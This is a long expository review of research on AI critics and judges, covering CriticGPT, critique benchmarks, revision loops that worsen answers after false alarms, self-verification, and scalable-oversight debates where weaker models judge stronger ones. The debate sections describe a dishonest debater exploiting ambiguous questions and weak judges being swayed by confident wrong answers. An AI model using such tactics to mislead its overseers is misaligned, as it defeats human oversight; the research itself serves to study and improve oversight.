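CriticGPT learned from paid contractors' ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the same general method that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Critiques are hard to rate when the rater doesn't know what is wrong with the code, so McAleese and colleagues had the contractors insert the bugs themselves.

To create training data for CriticGPT, a contractor inserted a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written and described it as if they had found it in a code review. In one example, the original function made a list of n separate empty lists, and the altered version made n references to a single list, so editing one would change them all. If an existing critic caught the bug in all three attempts, the contractor tried a trickier one. The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one based on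 the contractor's own description of the bug. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Raters agreed with each other more often when they knew what the bug was. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because the ratings were less consistent. However, inserting bugs also meant that most of the programs in the training data were faulty, so CriticGPT got little training in recognizing correct code.

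### What the raters found

McAleese and colleagues used two sets of test programs. One contained newly inserted bugs, and the other contained ChatGPT's own bugs that a human rater had already noticed. Raters compared four critiques of the same program at a time without knowing where they came from.

On the naturally occurring bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time and to the human reviewers' 62.8% of the time. On the inserted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the reviewers' more than 80% of the time. Both models caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. The reviewers wrote fewer comments and sometimes did not know the programming library involved, so specialists might have done better.

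The raters also scored, from 1 (no) to 7 (yes), whether each critique contained any nitpicks and whether it contained any "fake problems". Both were much more common in the models' critiques than in the human ones. CriticGPT had a lower rate than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still call it "quite high". Raters agreed less on these questions than on whether a critique had caught the known bug, so these measurements are less certain.

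One published CriticGPT critique identifies a real bug but also makes an unfounded complaint. ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called /safedir. Its code checked that the file's path started with "/safedir", and CriticGPT correctly flagged that a path in a similarly named directory, such as /safedir2, would also pass. CriticGPT also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, on the grounds that someone might need to write to them, but the task did not require write access.

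Every program in both test sets had a bug, so these results give no false-alarm rate for sound code. In a closer test, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT review answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person checked the answer with the critique in hand, and in 24% of these cases found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who had no critique gave such low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT therefore found serious faults that people had overlooked, but about three quarters of its reports did not lead the person checking to a serious fault. Some of those reports presumably described real but minor faults.

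### Rewarding a critic for longer critiques

Each of CriticGPT's comments follows a quotation from the code. McAleese and colleagues used this format to control how much the critic reports, with a method they call Force Sampling Beam Search. The software starts the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the model to pick a passage and comment on it. It generates four critiques this way and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then adds another quotation marker to each, generates four continuations of each and again keeps the best two. Four rounds produce 28 critiques (4 + 8 + 8 + 8), and the search selects the one with the highest total:

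total = reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Suppose the reward model gives a short critique with two quoted passages a score of 1.5, and a longer critique with five quoted passages a score of 0.9. With a length modifier of 0.1, their totals are 1.7 and 1.4, so the short critique wins. With a modifier of 0.3, the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the longer one wins despite its lower score from the reward model.

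McAleese and colleagues tried four settings of the modifier, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages. Raising the modifier made the critiques more comprehensive, meaning that they left out fewer serious problems, but it also added hallucinated problems and nitpicks. Similarly, models that hallucinated more bugs also caught more real ones. They normally used the four-passage setting but did not know which was best. To find out, they would have had to repeat the whole collection of training data for ChatGPT at each setting.

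Every candidate in the search begins with a forced quotation, so the critic can never return an empty critique, even when the code is sound. A schema that requires at least one entry has the same weakness. McAleese and colleagues used the critic without the search in their experiment with flawless answers.

Other developers set this trade-off in the prompt. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) uses a critic prompt that asks for up to five suspect passages, quoted word for word, and explains that "Coverage matters more than precision here". The same prompt tells the critic to report only errors it is certain about, which is hard to reconcile with favoring coverage, though it does allow "NO ERRORS" as an answer.

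### A person and a critic together

People can remove some of the false reports. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a first draft. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those by people working alone, and had fewer hallucinations and nitpicks than CriticGPT's. Teams of contractors and CriticGPT improved on the trade-off between comprehensiveness and false reports, since no setting of the search did as well on both.

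Despite this improvement, raters preferred the teams' critiques to purely human ones about as often as they preferred critiques from CriticGPT alone (60.4% and 62.8% of the time). Critics also helped little in a harder test, in which contractors had 20 minutes to tell a working solution to a programming contest problem from a faulty one without running either. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic could not spot the bugs because finding the solutions had taken far more computation than the critic used to review them.

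### Grading a critique by its verdict or by its fix

Many benchmarks check only whether the critic's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", matches the known answer, so that people don't have to read every critique. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how much this can miss by having graduate students read Qwen2.5-72B's critiques of solutions to 100 mathematics problems. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but almost a third of those (26.0% of all critiques) had poor analysis.

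As in Jin and Chen's code reviews, a right verdict can rest on an invented fault. A critic can also approve a correct solution while claiming that one of its steps is wrong. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic with 7 billion parameters. Their paper, *DeepCritic*, presents as a success an example in which the critic rejects a wrong solution for a false reason. The problem in the example asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers.

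The solution calls the first number x and the sum y², so 4x + 12 = y². It then asserts, without a valid reason, that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4, and the benchmark marks this step as wrong. The critic also rejects the step, but it says the claim is too strong and y only has to be even. The claim is actually true. Dividing the equation by 4 gives (y/2)² = x + 3, which is odd because x is even. So y is twice an odd number, and y − 2 and y + 2 are both multiples of 4. The critic's weaker condition would allow y = 4, which makes the four numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7, all odd. The step's fault is the missing justification, but a benchmark that compares only verdicts counts the critic's answer as correct.

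*RealCritic* instead has the critic write a corrected solution after its critique, and grades the correction. The benchmark contains 2,093 solutions to mathematics and science questions, about half of them correct, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%. GPT-4o averaged 55.1%, and o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, averaged 65.6%. GPT-4o scored 30.5% and 37.0% on two sets of specialised science questions, lower than if it had changed nothing.

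These low scores are partly due to models changing correct solutions into wrong ones. In a separate test with only wrong solutions, three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters corrected 38 to 42% of them. If they corrected the same share in the main test, they must have spoiled 20 to 30% of the correct solutions. This rough estimate suggests that even large models of that time often acted on faults that did not exist.

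Grading a critique by the fix it leads to can be misleading too. The critic might ignore its critique and solve the problem from scratch, in which case the grade measures its skill at mathematics. Tang and colleagues checked 100 critiques for such shortcuts and found that 98% followed the instructions. An invented fault in a correct solution can also go undetected if the "corrected" version reaches the same answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique for training only if it leads to a correct answer and passes a check for relevance and usefulness.

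*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) requires critics to identify the wrong step and correct it. In one of its examples, a critic correctly identified the wrong step in a problem about handshakes but changed the answer to 22, when the correct answer was 12.

### Size and false alarms

Early evidence suggested that small models could hardly criticise at all. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, had models judge 3,000 answers to questions about mathematics, code and common misconceptions. Medium-sized and smaller models from Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's LLaMA families did about as well as guessing. The largest PaLM 2 model did clearly better on mathematics and misconceptions, but scored only 54% on code. These models had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, which may partly explain their weakness.

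Larger models also missed fewer bugs in the CriticGPT study, where McAleese and colleagues compared models that had used between one ten-thousandth and all of GPT-4's training computation. They estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computation to match a critic trained for the task.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separately measures how often a critic objects to sound work, which none of the results above shows. It has 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, in which experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The critic has to name that step or answer that there is none. The table gives results for the easiest set (school problems) and one of the two hardest (olympiad problems). The Qwen3 rows come from *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which used the same benchmark.

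| Critic | School: false alarms (%) | School: errors located (%) | Olympiad: false alarms (%) | Olympiad: errors located (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94 | 44 | 99 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 41 | 71 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 | 55 | 24 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 63 | 9 | 37 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 18 | 17 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 55 | 27 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 70 | 34 | 45 |
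| o1-mini | 2 | 89 | 8 | 75 |

The small models of 2024 failed in opposite ways. Llama-3.1-8B accepted almost no correct solutions, although it had graded 87% of answers correctly when Laddha and colleagues gave it the answer key. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted nearly every correct solution but found almost no errors. The benchmark's main score, labelled F1, is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on wrong solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. It averaged 5.1 for Llama and 6.7 for Qwen2.5-Coder, so the score alone does not show which way a model fails.

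Some of the apparent false alarms may be replies with no readable answer. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), an untrained Qwen3-8B critic followed the required format in only 43.4% of its outputs. Most of the table's figures for 2024 models come from a majority vote over eight replies. With a single reply, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted only 20% of the correct solutions to school problems and located none of the errors, most likely because many of its replies were unusable. But voting can also add false alarms. Qwen2.5-7B's false-alarm rate on school problems was 34% with a single reply and 67% with the vote.

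Newer small models do much better. Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, located more errors in the olympiad solutions than GPT-4o had and raised fewer false alarms. In one false alarm, it rejected a step that called a rectangle 4 yards long and 5 yards wide, objecting over which dimension was the length and which was the width, although the area was 20 square yards either way. Zhou and colleagues found that such explanations often seemed to justify a verdict the model had already reached.

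They also tried a prompt that told the models to be more critical. Averaged over the benchmark's four sets, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's false-alarm rate from 14.5% to 39.5%, but the share of errors the model located rose only from 12% to 16%. With the same prompt, Qwen3-8B located 61% of the errors instead of 55%, and its false-alarm rate fell slightly, from 18% to 17%. Telling a critic to be strict therefore seems useful only if it can already find the errors.

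Zhou and colleagues could also change a model's strictness without changing the prompt, by adjusting its internal activity just before it assessed each step. On one dataset, this removed up to 56.5% of Qwen3-8B's false alarms, but making a model more lenient on every solution also made it miss more errors. Another version avoided most of these additional missed errors by first estimating whether the solution was correct and adjusting the strictness accordingly. It raised Qwen3-8B's F1 from 69.9 to 72.3, slightly above the 71.6 of the larger Qwen3-14B.

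### Small critics with extra training

Training can make a model better at distinguishing faulty steps from correct ones, not just change how readily it reports faults. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on human labels of individual solution steps. On school problems, the share of errors it located rose from 16% to 53%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 5%. On olympiad problems, the share of errors located rose from 7% to 30%, while the false-alarm rate rose only from 12% to 14%. The trained model is a judge rather than a critic because it labels each step without explaining what is wrong.

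DeepCritic does explain its verdicts. Yang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,500 long critiques by the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, which had checked each step and then criticised its own check. They then applied reinforcement learning on about 40,000 labelled examples. The model's average F1 over six test sets, calculated as in *ProcessBench*, rose from 34.1 to 67.1. GPT-4o scored 58.2. The reinforcement learning rewarded only the final verdict, which may be why DeepCritic could reject the step about even integers for a false reason. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards a critic when its feedback leads to a better answer, and its two critics averaged 68 and 77 on *ProcessBench*.

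Small critics can also learn from inserted errors, and a program can insert them instead of the people who did so for CriticGPT. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes a critic with 4 billion parameters that checks whether an answer cites the data in a table correctly. For one version, a program inserted the errors by fixed rules, which was faster and cheaper than having larger models label the data.

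In at least one case, training both reduced false alarms and improved diagnoses. The critic in *LEDGE* (2026) checks generated images and proposes edits to those with mistakes. Fine-tuning reduced the share of correct images for which it proposed edits from 22.0% to 6.5%, and raised the share of exact diagnoses from 33.3% to 70.8%.

Small critics still miss most errors in solutions to the hardest problems. *Hard2Verify* (2025) is a benchmark of solutions to recent problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and similar competitions. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, even when it reasoned at length, accepted 94% of the correct solutions but located only 13% of the errors. Fine-tuning raised the share of errors located by a somewhat larger model, gpt-oss-20B, from 19% to 29%. But its false-alarm rate also rose, from about 10% to 24%, so part of the gain may come from flagging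 errors more often.

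## Acting on a judge's reports: when revision makes the answer worse

A false alarm does little harm if a person reads and discards it, as the contractors often did with CriticGPT's comments. Many automated systems instead send the report back to the model that wrote the answer and have it revise. A false alarm can then damage sound work directly, whereas the flight-booking judge's errors spread through training. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak measured this damage while varying only the material they gave the judge. They call a judge "blind" if it sees an output without the material the output had to follow, such as the user's instruction or a source document, and "informed" if it sees both.

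### One round of revision

The main test used IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions include requirements that a program can check, such as length, format or keywords. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses covering 1,664 of these requirements. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-priced Google model, judged each response three times. The model that wrote the response was then given every fault Flash reported in any of the three rounds and revised once, and a program rescored the result. For comparison, the two small models also revised with only an instruction to revise, and with an accurate list of the requirements they had missed.

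| Feedback to the writer | Requirements met (%) | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84 | – | – |
| Blind judge's report | 70 | 90 | 331 |
| Only told to revise | 87 | 98 | 56 |
| Informed judge's report | 88 | about 128 | 64 |
| True list of defects | 90 | about 111 | 13 |

Revising with the blind judge's reports fixed about as many requirements as revising with the bare instruction, but broke six times as many. Of the 331 broken requirements, the judge had wrongly flagged 185 as unmet. The other 146 were side effects of edits aimed at something else.

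Simple arithmetic shows why good first drafts are so vulnerable. Let a be the share of requirements met before revision, b the share of those that revision breaks, and x the share of the unmet ones that it fixes. Then

share met afterwards = a·(1 − b) + (1 − a)·x

Revision helps only if b, the share of met requirements that it breaks, is smaller than x·(1 − a)/a, where x is the share of unmet requirements that it fixes and a is the share met at the start. With the blind judge, a was 0.84 and the writers fixed about 34% of the unmet requirements. They could therefore have broken about 6% of the met ones without a net loss, but they broke about 24%. If only half of the requirements had been met at the start, the limit would have been 34%, and the same rates would have produced a small gain.

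Even the true list led the writers to fix only about two in five of the unmet requirements. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that correct feedback doesn't guarantee a good revision. They gave 19 models complete and correct reports of broken rules on word counts, required words and sentence structure. After up to eight revisions, the models' average success ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, and the larger Qwen3 14B only 43.2%. Failed attempts often repeated an earlier version of the text word for word.

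### More rounds, other tasks and a second judge

Kumar and colleagues repeated the loop on 300 of the responses, judging them afresh in each round. With the blind judge, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. With the informed judge, it rose to 92.6% after three rounds, compared with 89.9% for the bare instruction to revise. But this advantage depended on the informed judge reading each response three times, since with a single reading the share ended at 87.4%, below the bare instruction.

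A judge is more realistically missing part of the task than all of it. For example, a company might put its format rules in a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives, and show the judge only the user's request. Kumar and colleagues imitated this by removing the checkable requirements from the requests. One round of revision then lowered the share of requirements met by 8.0 points, and two repeats gave losses of 8.0 and 8.4. In a separate run, having the writer act only on the blind judge's most serious complaint reduced the loss from 10.1 points to 3.8.

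The results were less uniform on two other tasks, each with 300 questions and Llama-3.1-8B as the writer. On HaluEval QA, a set of factual questions, the blind judge saw the question and lacked only the background text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it saw the worked solution but not the problem.

| Feedback to the writer | HaluEval QA: correct (%) | GSM8K: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
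| Before any revision | 77 | 88 |
| Blind judge's report | 73 | 85 |
| Only told to revise | 74 | 69 |
| Informed judge's report | 78 | 86 |
| Told truthfully which answers are wrong | 81 | 91 |

On HaluEval, the blind judge did no measurable harm beyond that of revision itself. On GSM8K, the bare instruction to revise did more harm than any other feedback, making 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a writer can check a format rule by rereading the instruction, but has nothing further to consult after finishing a calculation. The request to revise may also have implied that the solution was wrong, as a presupposing prompt does.

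Even when Gemini saw the problem, only about a fifth of its reports on GSM8K arithmetic were right. The small-tier Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better as a critic. When informed, it improved results by 7.1 points on IFEval, 15.7 on HaluEval and 5.7 on GSM8K. When blind, it lowered results on all three. Withholding information did harm with both judges, but supplying it clearly helped on all three tasks only with Haiku.

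### Information compared with capability

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a better judge can make up for missing material by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini's list price was $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written, and Opus cost $5 and $25, or 17 and 10 times as much. The judges read 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which people have labelled whether a source document supports each claim.

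Without the document, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, little better than guessing. With it, their balanced accuracy was between 0.775 and 0.795. Giving Gemini the document cut its false-alarm rate from 43% to 15%.

A blind judge cannot tell when an answer overlooks information in the retrieved passages. In one of the study's examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not include a price, but one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The judge approved this cautious answer all three times when blind and flagged it once it could read the passages.

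The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because nobody can tell whether a document supports a claim without reading it. It shows that capability cannot replace missing evidence, not that capability matters little. The more capable judge did better once the judges had the evidence in a second collection, RAGTruth, in which people marked the errors in answers written from retrieved passages. All three judges scored an F1 of about 0.2 without the source, but with it Opus reached 0.476 and Gemini 0.336.

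Seeing the source does not always help a judge. On summaries of long documents, it raised Gemini's balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. On translations from English, seeing the original lowered the share of errors Gemini found by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian.

### What raised and lowered the number of false alarms

Kumar and colleagues also counted false alarms per sound answer on RAGTruth under different conditions. The figures come from separate set-ups with different starting points, so they can't be added together or ranked.

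| Change | Set-up | False alarms per sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a plausible but wrong document | Judge that had seen only the answer | 12.4 → 20.9 |
| Adding the right document | Judge that had seen only the answer | 12.4 → 7.5 |
| Stating what counts as a defect | Average over several combinations of other inputs | down by 3.59 |
| Requiring a cited source sentence for each complaint | Judge that already had the question, source and requirements | 3.36 → 2.88 |

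The wrong document was a source of similar length taken from another question. It also raised the share of real errors the judge found (its recall) from 61% to 76%, apparently because the judge flagged more text and some of the extra flags hit errors by chance. A team that measured only recall would have concluded that the wrong document helped.

For the citation test, the researchers numbered the source sentences and told the judge to cite one for each complaint. Recall fell by only half a point. The test had just 33 sound answers, and complaints about them fell from 111 to 95, short of the 25% reduction the researchers had predicted. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models that check legal citations and found, by contrast, that prompts grounded in the cited page raised recall but also raised the false-alarm rate, by 1.0 to 24.7 points. In 92% of the hard cases with a verbatim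 quotation that the models missed, the quoted words were absent from the cited page, so a text search could have caught these cases.

A reference answer can mislead a judge too. On news summaries, Gemini flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had only the article, and 70% when it also had a good summary written by a person. An article can have many acceptable summaries, and Gemini seems to have treated anything missing from the human one as unsupported. On HaluEval's questions, which have a single right answer, the reference answer helped more than the background text did, with a balanced accuracy of 0.919 against 0.852. The small judges in the SLMJury study also had reference answers to questions with a single right answer.

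Incomplete information can cause misses instead. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested whether judges noticed when an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. Given both documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the prompt also contained an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force, it caught only one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete helped three of the four recover most of the catches they had lost, but it also brought back false alarms.

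### How firm the results are

The three researchers, who work at the company Hosho, wrote down 83 testable predictions before running the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the numerical threshold set in advance and 50 went in the predicted direction. Their theory treats a judge as a control mechanism, like a thermostat, and most of the quantitative predictions they derived from it failed. They correctly predicted that a blind judge's reports would lead to worse results on IFEval than no report, and that the loss would grow with every round. But they kept the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers cannot confirm when they were made.

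Kumar and colleagues argue that the precision of a judge's reports determines whether revision helps, but they drew this idea from the IFEval results after a different prediction had failed. The idea then held on HaluEval and GSM8K, though each had only three kinds of feedback to rank, and one of those was perfect by design. The researchers also hadn't planned the tests with hidden requirements and with Haiku as the judge, but they ran each three times and the direction of the results did not change.

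### Models that check their own answers

The simplest revision loop uses one model as both writer and judge. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) had GPT-4 solve 100 problems of each of four kinds, check its own solutions and try again, for up to 15 rounds. The four kinds were the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), graph colouring (giving linked points different colours), Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks) and Mystery Blocksworld (the same planning task in disguised wording). In a second version of the experiment, an error-free program replaced GPT-4 as the checker and reported only whether the solution was valid.

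| Problem | First answer (% solved) | GPT-4 checks itself (% solved) | Program checks (% solved) | Valid solutions that GPT-4 rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 21 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 96 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 15 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 97 |

Self-checking lowered performance on three of the four types of problem. Graph colouring is the clearest case, since the losses on the other two were only a few problems in a hundred. GPT-4 rejected nearly every valid colouring and replaced it with a worse one, and its critiques cited made-up links between points. Self-checking helped only on Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected the fewest valid plans.

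The content of the feedback mattered little. GPT-4 solved 40% of the graph-colouring problems and 68% of the Blocksworld ones when it was asked the same question up to 15 times with no feedback and the program picked out a valid answer. Most of the loop's benefit came from many attempts and a checker that never rejected a valid answer.

Models newer than GPT-4 have shown the same problem. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,340 university-level materials science questions, had five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, review and revise their answers. Revision worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a fault that was not there. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, as expected, since easy questions have more right answers that revision can make wrong. Snorkel AI's *The self-critique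 paradox* (2025) reports a far larger drop on easy visual tasks, from 98.1% to 56.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this company blog post covers only 50 tasks and sorted them by the model's first score, so some of the high scores would have fallen by chance alone.

Self-correction works better where an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models for true-or-false values that satisfy logical formulas, which are hard to find but simple to verify. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and spoiled none of its correct answers. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 13.25% of all its answers from right to wrong and 12.75% from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points.

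Even when a model correctly flags a wrong answer, its replacement is often wrong too. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the replacement was wrong in 53% to 94% of these cases.

### When the writer ignores the judge

How much damage a judge does also depends on how readily the writer follows its advice. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, write one solution to each of 100 olympiad problems. Three different reviewers then checked the same solutions, and Flash-Lite revised the ones each reviewer rejected.

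| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | Correct after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (the writer itself) | 85 | 35 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56 | 2 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0 | 52 |

Gemini found the most errors, catching 41 of the 48 wrong answers when it reviewed its own work, but it also rejected 18 correct ones, and its 6-point accuracy gain could be due to chance. The more selective gpt-oss-20b was more useful, raising accuracy by 12 points without making any correct answer wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, which had rejected nearly every correct solution in *ProcessBench*, accepted almost everything here and changed no final answer. It had mostly returned empty text when given a longer prompt, so its behaviour reflects the prompt more than it reflects small models in general.

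Gemini's 18 false alarms did little damage because the writer kept its original answer in 15 cases. In the other three, it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. One of these problems involved circles drawn through sets of three points. The writer had correctly answered 17, but changed its answer to 7 after the reviewer objected that some of the circles must coincide. Tanveer calculates that if the writer had acted on all 18 objections, accuracy would have ended below the 52% it reached without any review.

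A writing model that follows feedback more readily can therefore turn harmless false alarms into errors. *Opera* (2026) gave software agents a critic's notes as they worked. It found that stronger agents solved more tasks they would otherwise have failed, but also failed more often on tasks they would otherwise have solved. The study suggests that stronger agents may act on feedback more readily. If so, a team that upgrades its writing model would need to remeasure its judge's effect, even if the judge has not changed.

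## Judges weaker than the systems they oversee

A team that upgrades its writing model but keeps the same small judge may end up with a judge that could not have done the work it checks. This is a case of scalable oversight, the problem of how people, or models they trust, can supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that a weaker system's feedback can improve a stronger one further if its judgments are accurate, but that training on inaccurate judgments rewards whatever the judge wrongly approves.

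### When checking is easier than doing

The hope that weaker judges can oversee stronger systems rests on tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. Finding two numbers whose product is 2,021,027 takes a long search by hand, but anyone can multiply 1,009 by 2,003 in a minute. The logical formulas on which Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected itself so well are of this kind, because the answer contains everything needed to check it.

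Few of the outputs that judges read are like this. A single counterexample proves a program faulty, but proving it sound means considering every input. A weak judge might therefore recognise a fault that someone else points out, even if it could not have found the fault itself. The judge also needs the relevant evidence, and the comparison of blind and informed judges showed that capability cannot replace it. Its mistakes must also differ from those of the system it checks.

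### Weak judges with the help of a debate

Debate is meant to exploit the first of these conditions. Two strong models argue for opposite answers, each with a reason to expose the other's errors, and a weaker judge picks the winner. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a broad early test at Google DeepMind. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters and Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself as judges, all now far behind current models.

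The judges chose between two answers to each question, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. They quoted from it, and a program marked whether each quotation was genuine. In five others, on subjects such as school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same text as the debaters and was only less capable. The ninth task used questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge.

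Each judge answered alone, after a three-round debate, or after a "consultancy", in which a single model argued for one answer and the judge questioned it. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. But the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone, which is a better test of whether debate helps.

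| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Same text for judge and debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No clear difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

Debate helped mainly when it supplied information the judge lacked, and even then every judge did better when it read the article. When the judge lacked ability instead of information, debate helped little or not at all. Gemma 7B, the small model, gained nothing from debate on either kind of task. Kenton and colleagues think it was too weak to learn much from the arguments.

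A review of 24 debates that the strongest judge had decided wrongly included 12 about logic puzzles, which give a list of statements such as "Fae is a cat" and ask what follows. In 11 of these, the judge itself made a logical error, often failing to recognize that the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. In the other 12 debates, which were about common misconceptions, the judge erred for more varied reasons. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer.

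In another version, the consultant argued for whichever answer it believed. It was right on 84% of the questions where the judge had the same text, so a judge that always agreed would also have scored 84%. The judges came close to always agreeing, and the consultant convinced them about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second model argued against the first one's choice, the judges caught many more of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. Debate therefore reduced misses and increased false alarms, much as a stricter prompt does.

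This matters because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, everyday use of a chatbot resembles a consultancy, in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. However, Kenton and colleagues tested only prompted models. They did not train debaters to win or judges to follow debates, and either kind of training might change the results.

### Flaws that experts have marked

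A judge can reach the right verdict in a debate without understanding what was wrong. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected difficult problems with long solutions in which experts had marked the errors. They then asked five models whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. Of the five, o3-mini is small-tier, and the weakest, Llama 3.3, has 70 billion parameters.

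The medical solutions are GPT-4's answers to exam questions, chosen so that about four in five were wrong. The science set pairs each graduate-level question with a correct solution and a deceptive one. Most of the deceptive solutions are GPT-4 drafts that specialists, nearly all with doctorates, reworked to fool non-experts with internet access. The table's last column for each subject gives the share of flawed solutions in which the model identified the flaw that the expert had marked.

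| Judge | Medicine: false alarms (%) | Medicine: flawed solutions rejected (%) | Medicine: right flaw named (%) | Science: false alarms (%) | Science: flawed solutions rejected (%) | Science: right flaw named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 24 | 5 | 46 | 68 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 48 | 30 | 34 | 75 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 56 | 36 | 62 | 96 | 53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | 79 | 54 | 42 | 92 | 65 |
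| o3-mini | 0 | 78 | 66 | 45 | 96 | 62 |
| One clinician | 8 | 44 | 34 | – | – | – |

The same judges were lenient in medicine and harsh in science. Llama approved every correct medical answer, but also three quarters of the wrong ones. Even o3-mini rejected 45% of the correct science solutions. If one science solution in ten were flawed, only about 19% of o3-mini's rejections would be right.

Wrong benchmark answers may justify some of these rejections, but they cannot explain them all. The false-alarm rates run from 34% to 62%, while the highest estimate that Recchia and colleagues cite for the share of wrong answers in the original science benchmark is 26%, and they removed seven questions that their experts doubted. The prompt probably contributed, because it instructed the models to look for "potential subtle errors" and to pay special attention to ones that are easy to overlook. But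 it cannot be the whole cause, because the medical prompt followed the same template and produced almost no false alarms.

Many correct rejections were based on the wrong flaw. GPT-4o rejected 75% of the flawed science solutions but named the marked error in only 41%, just over half of those it rejected. A Claude model decided whether each description matched the marked error, which could favour other Claude models.

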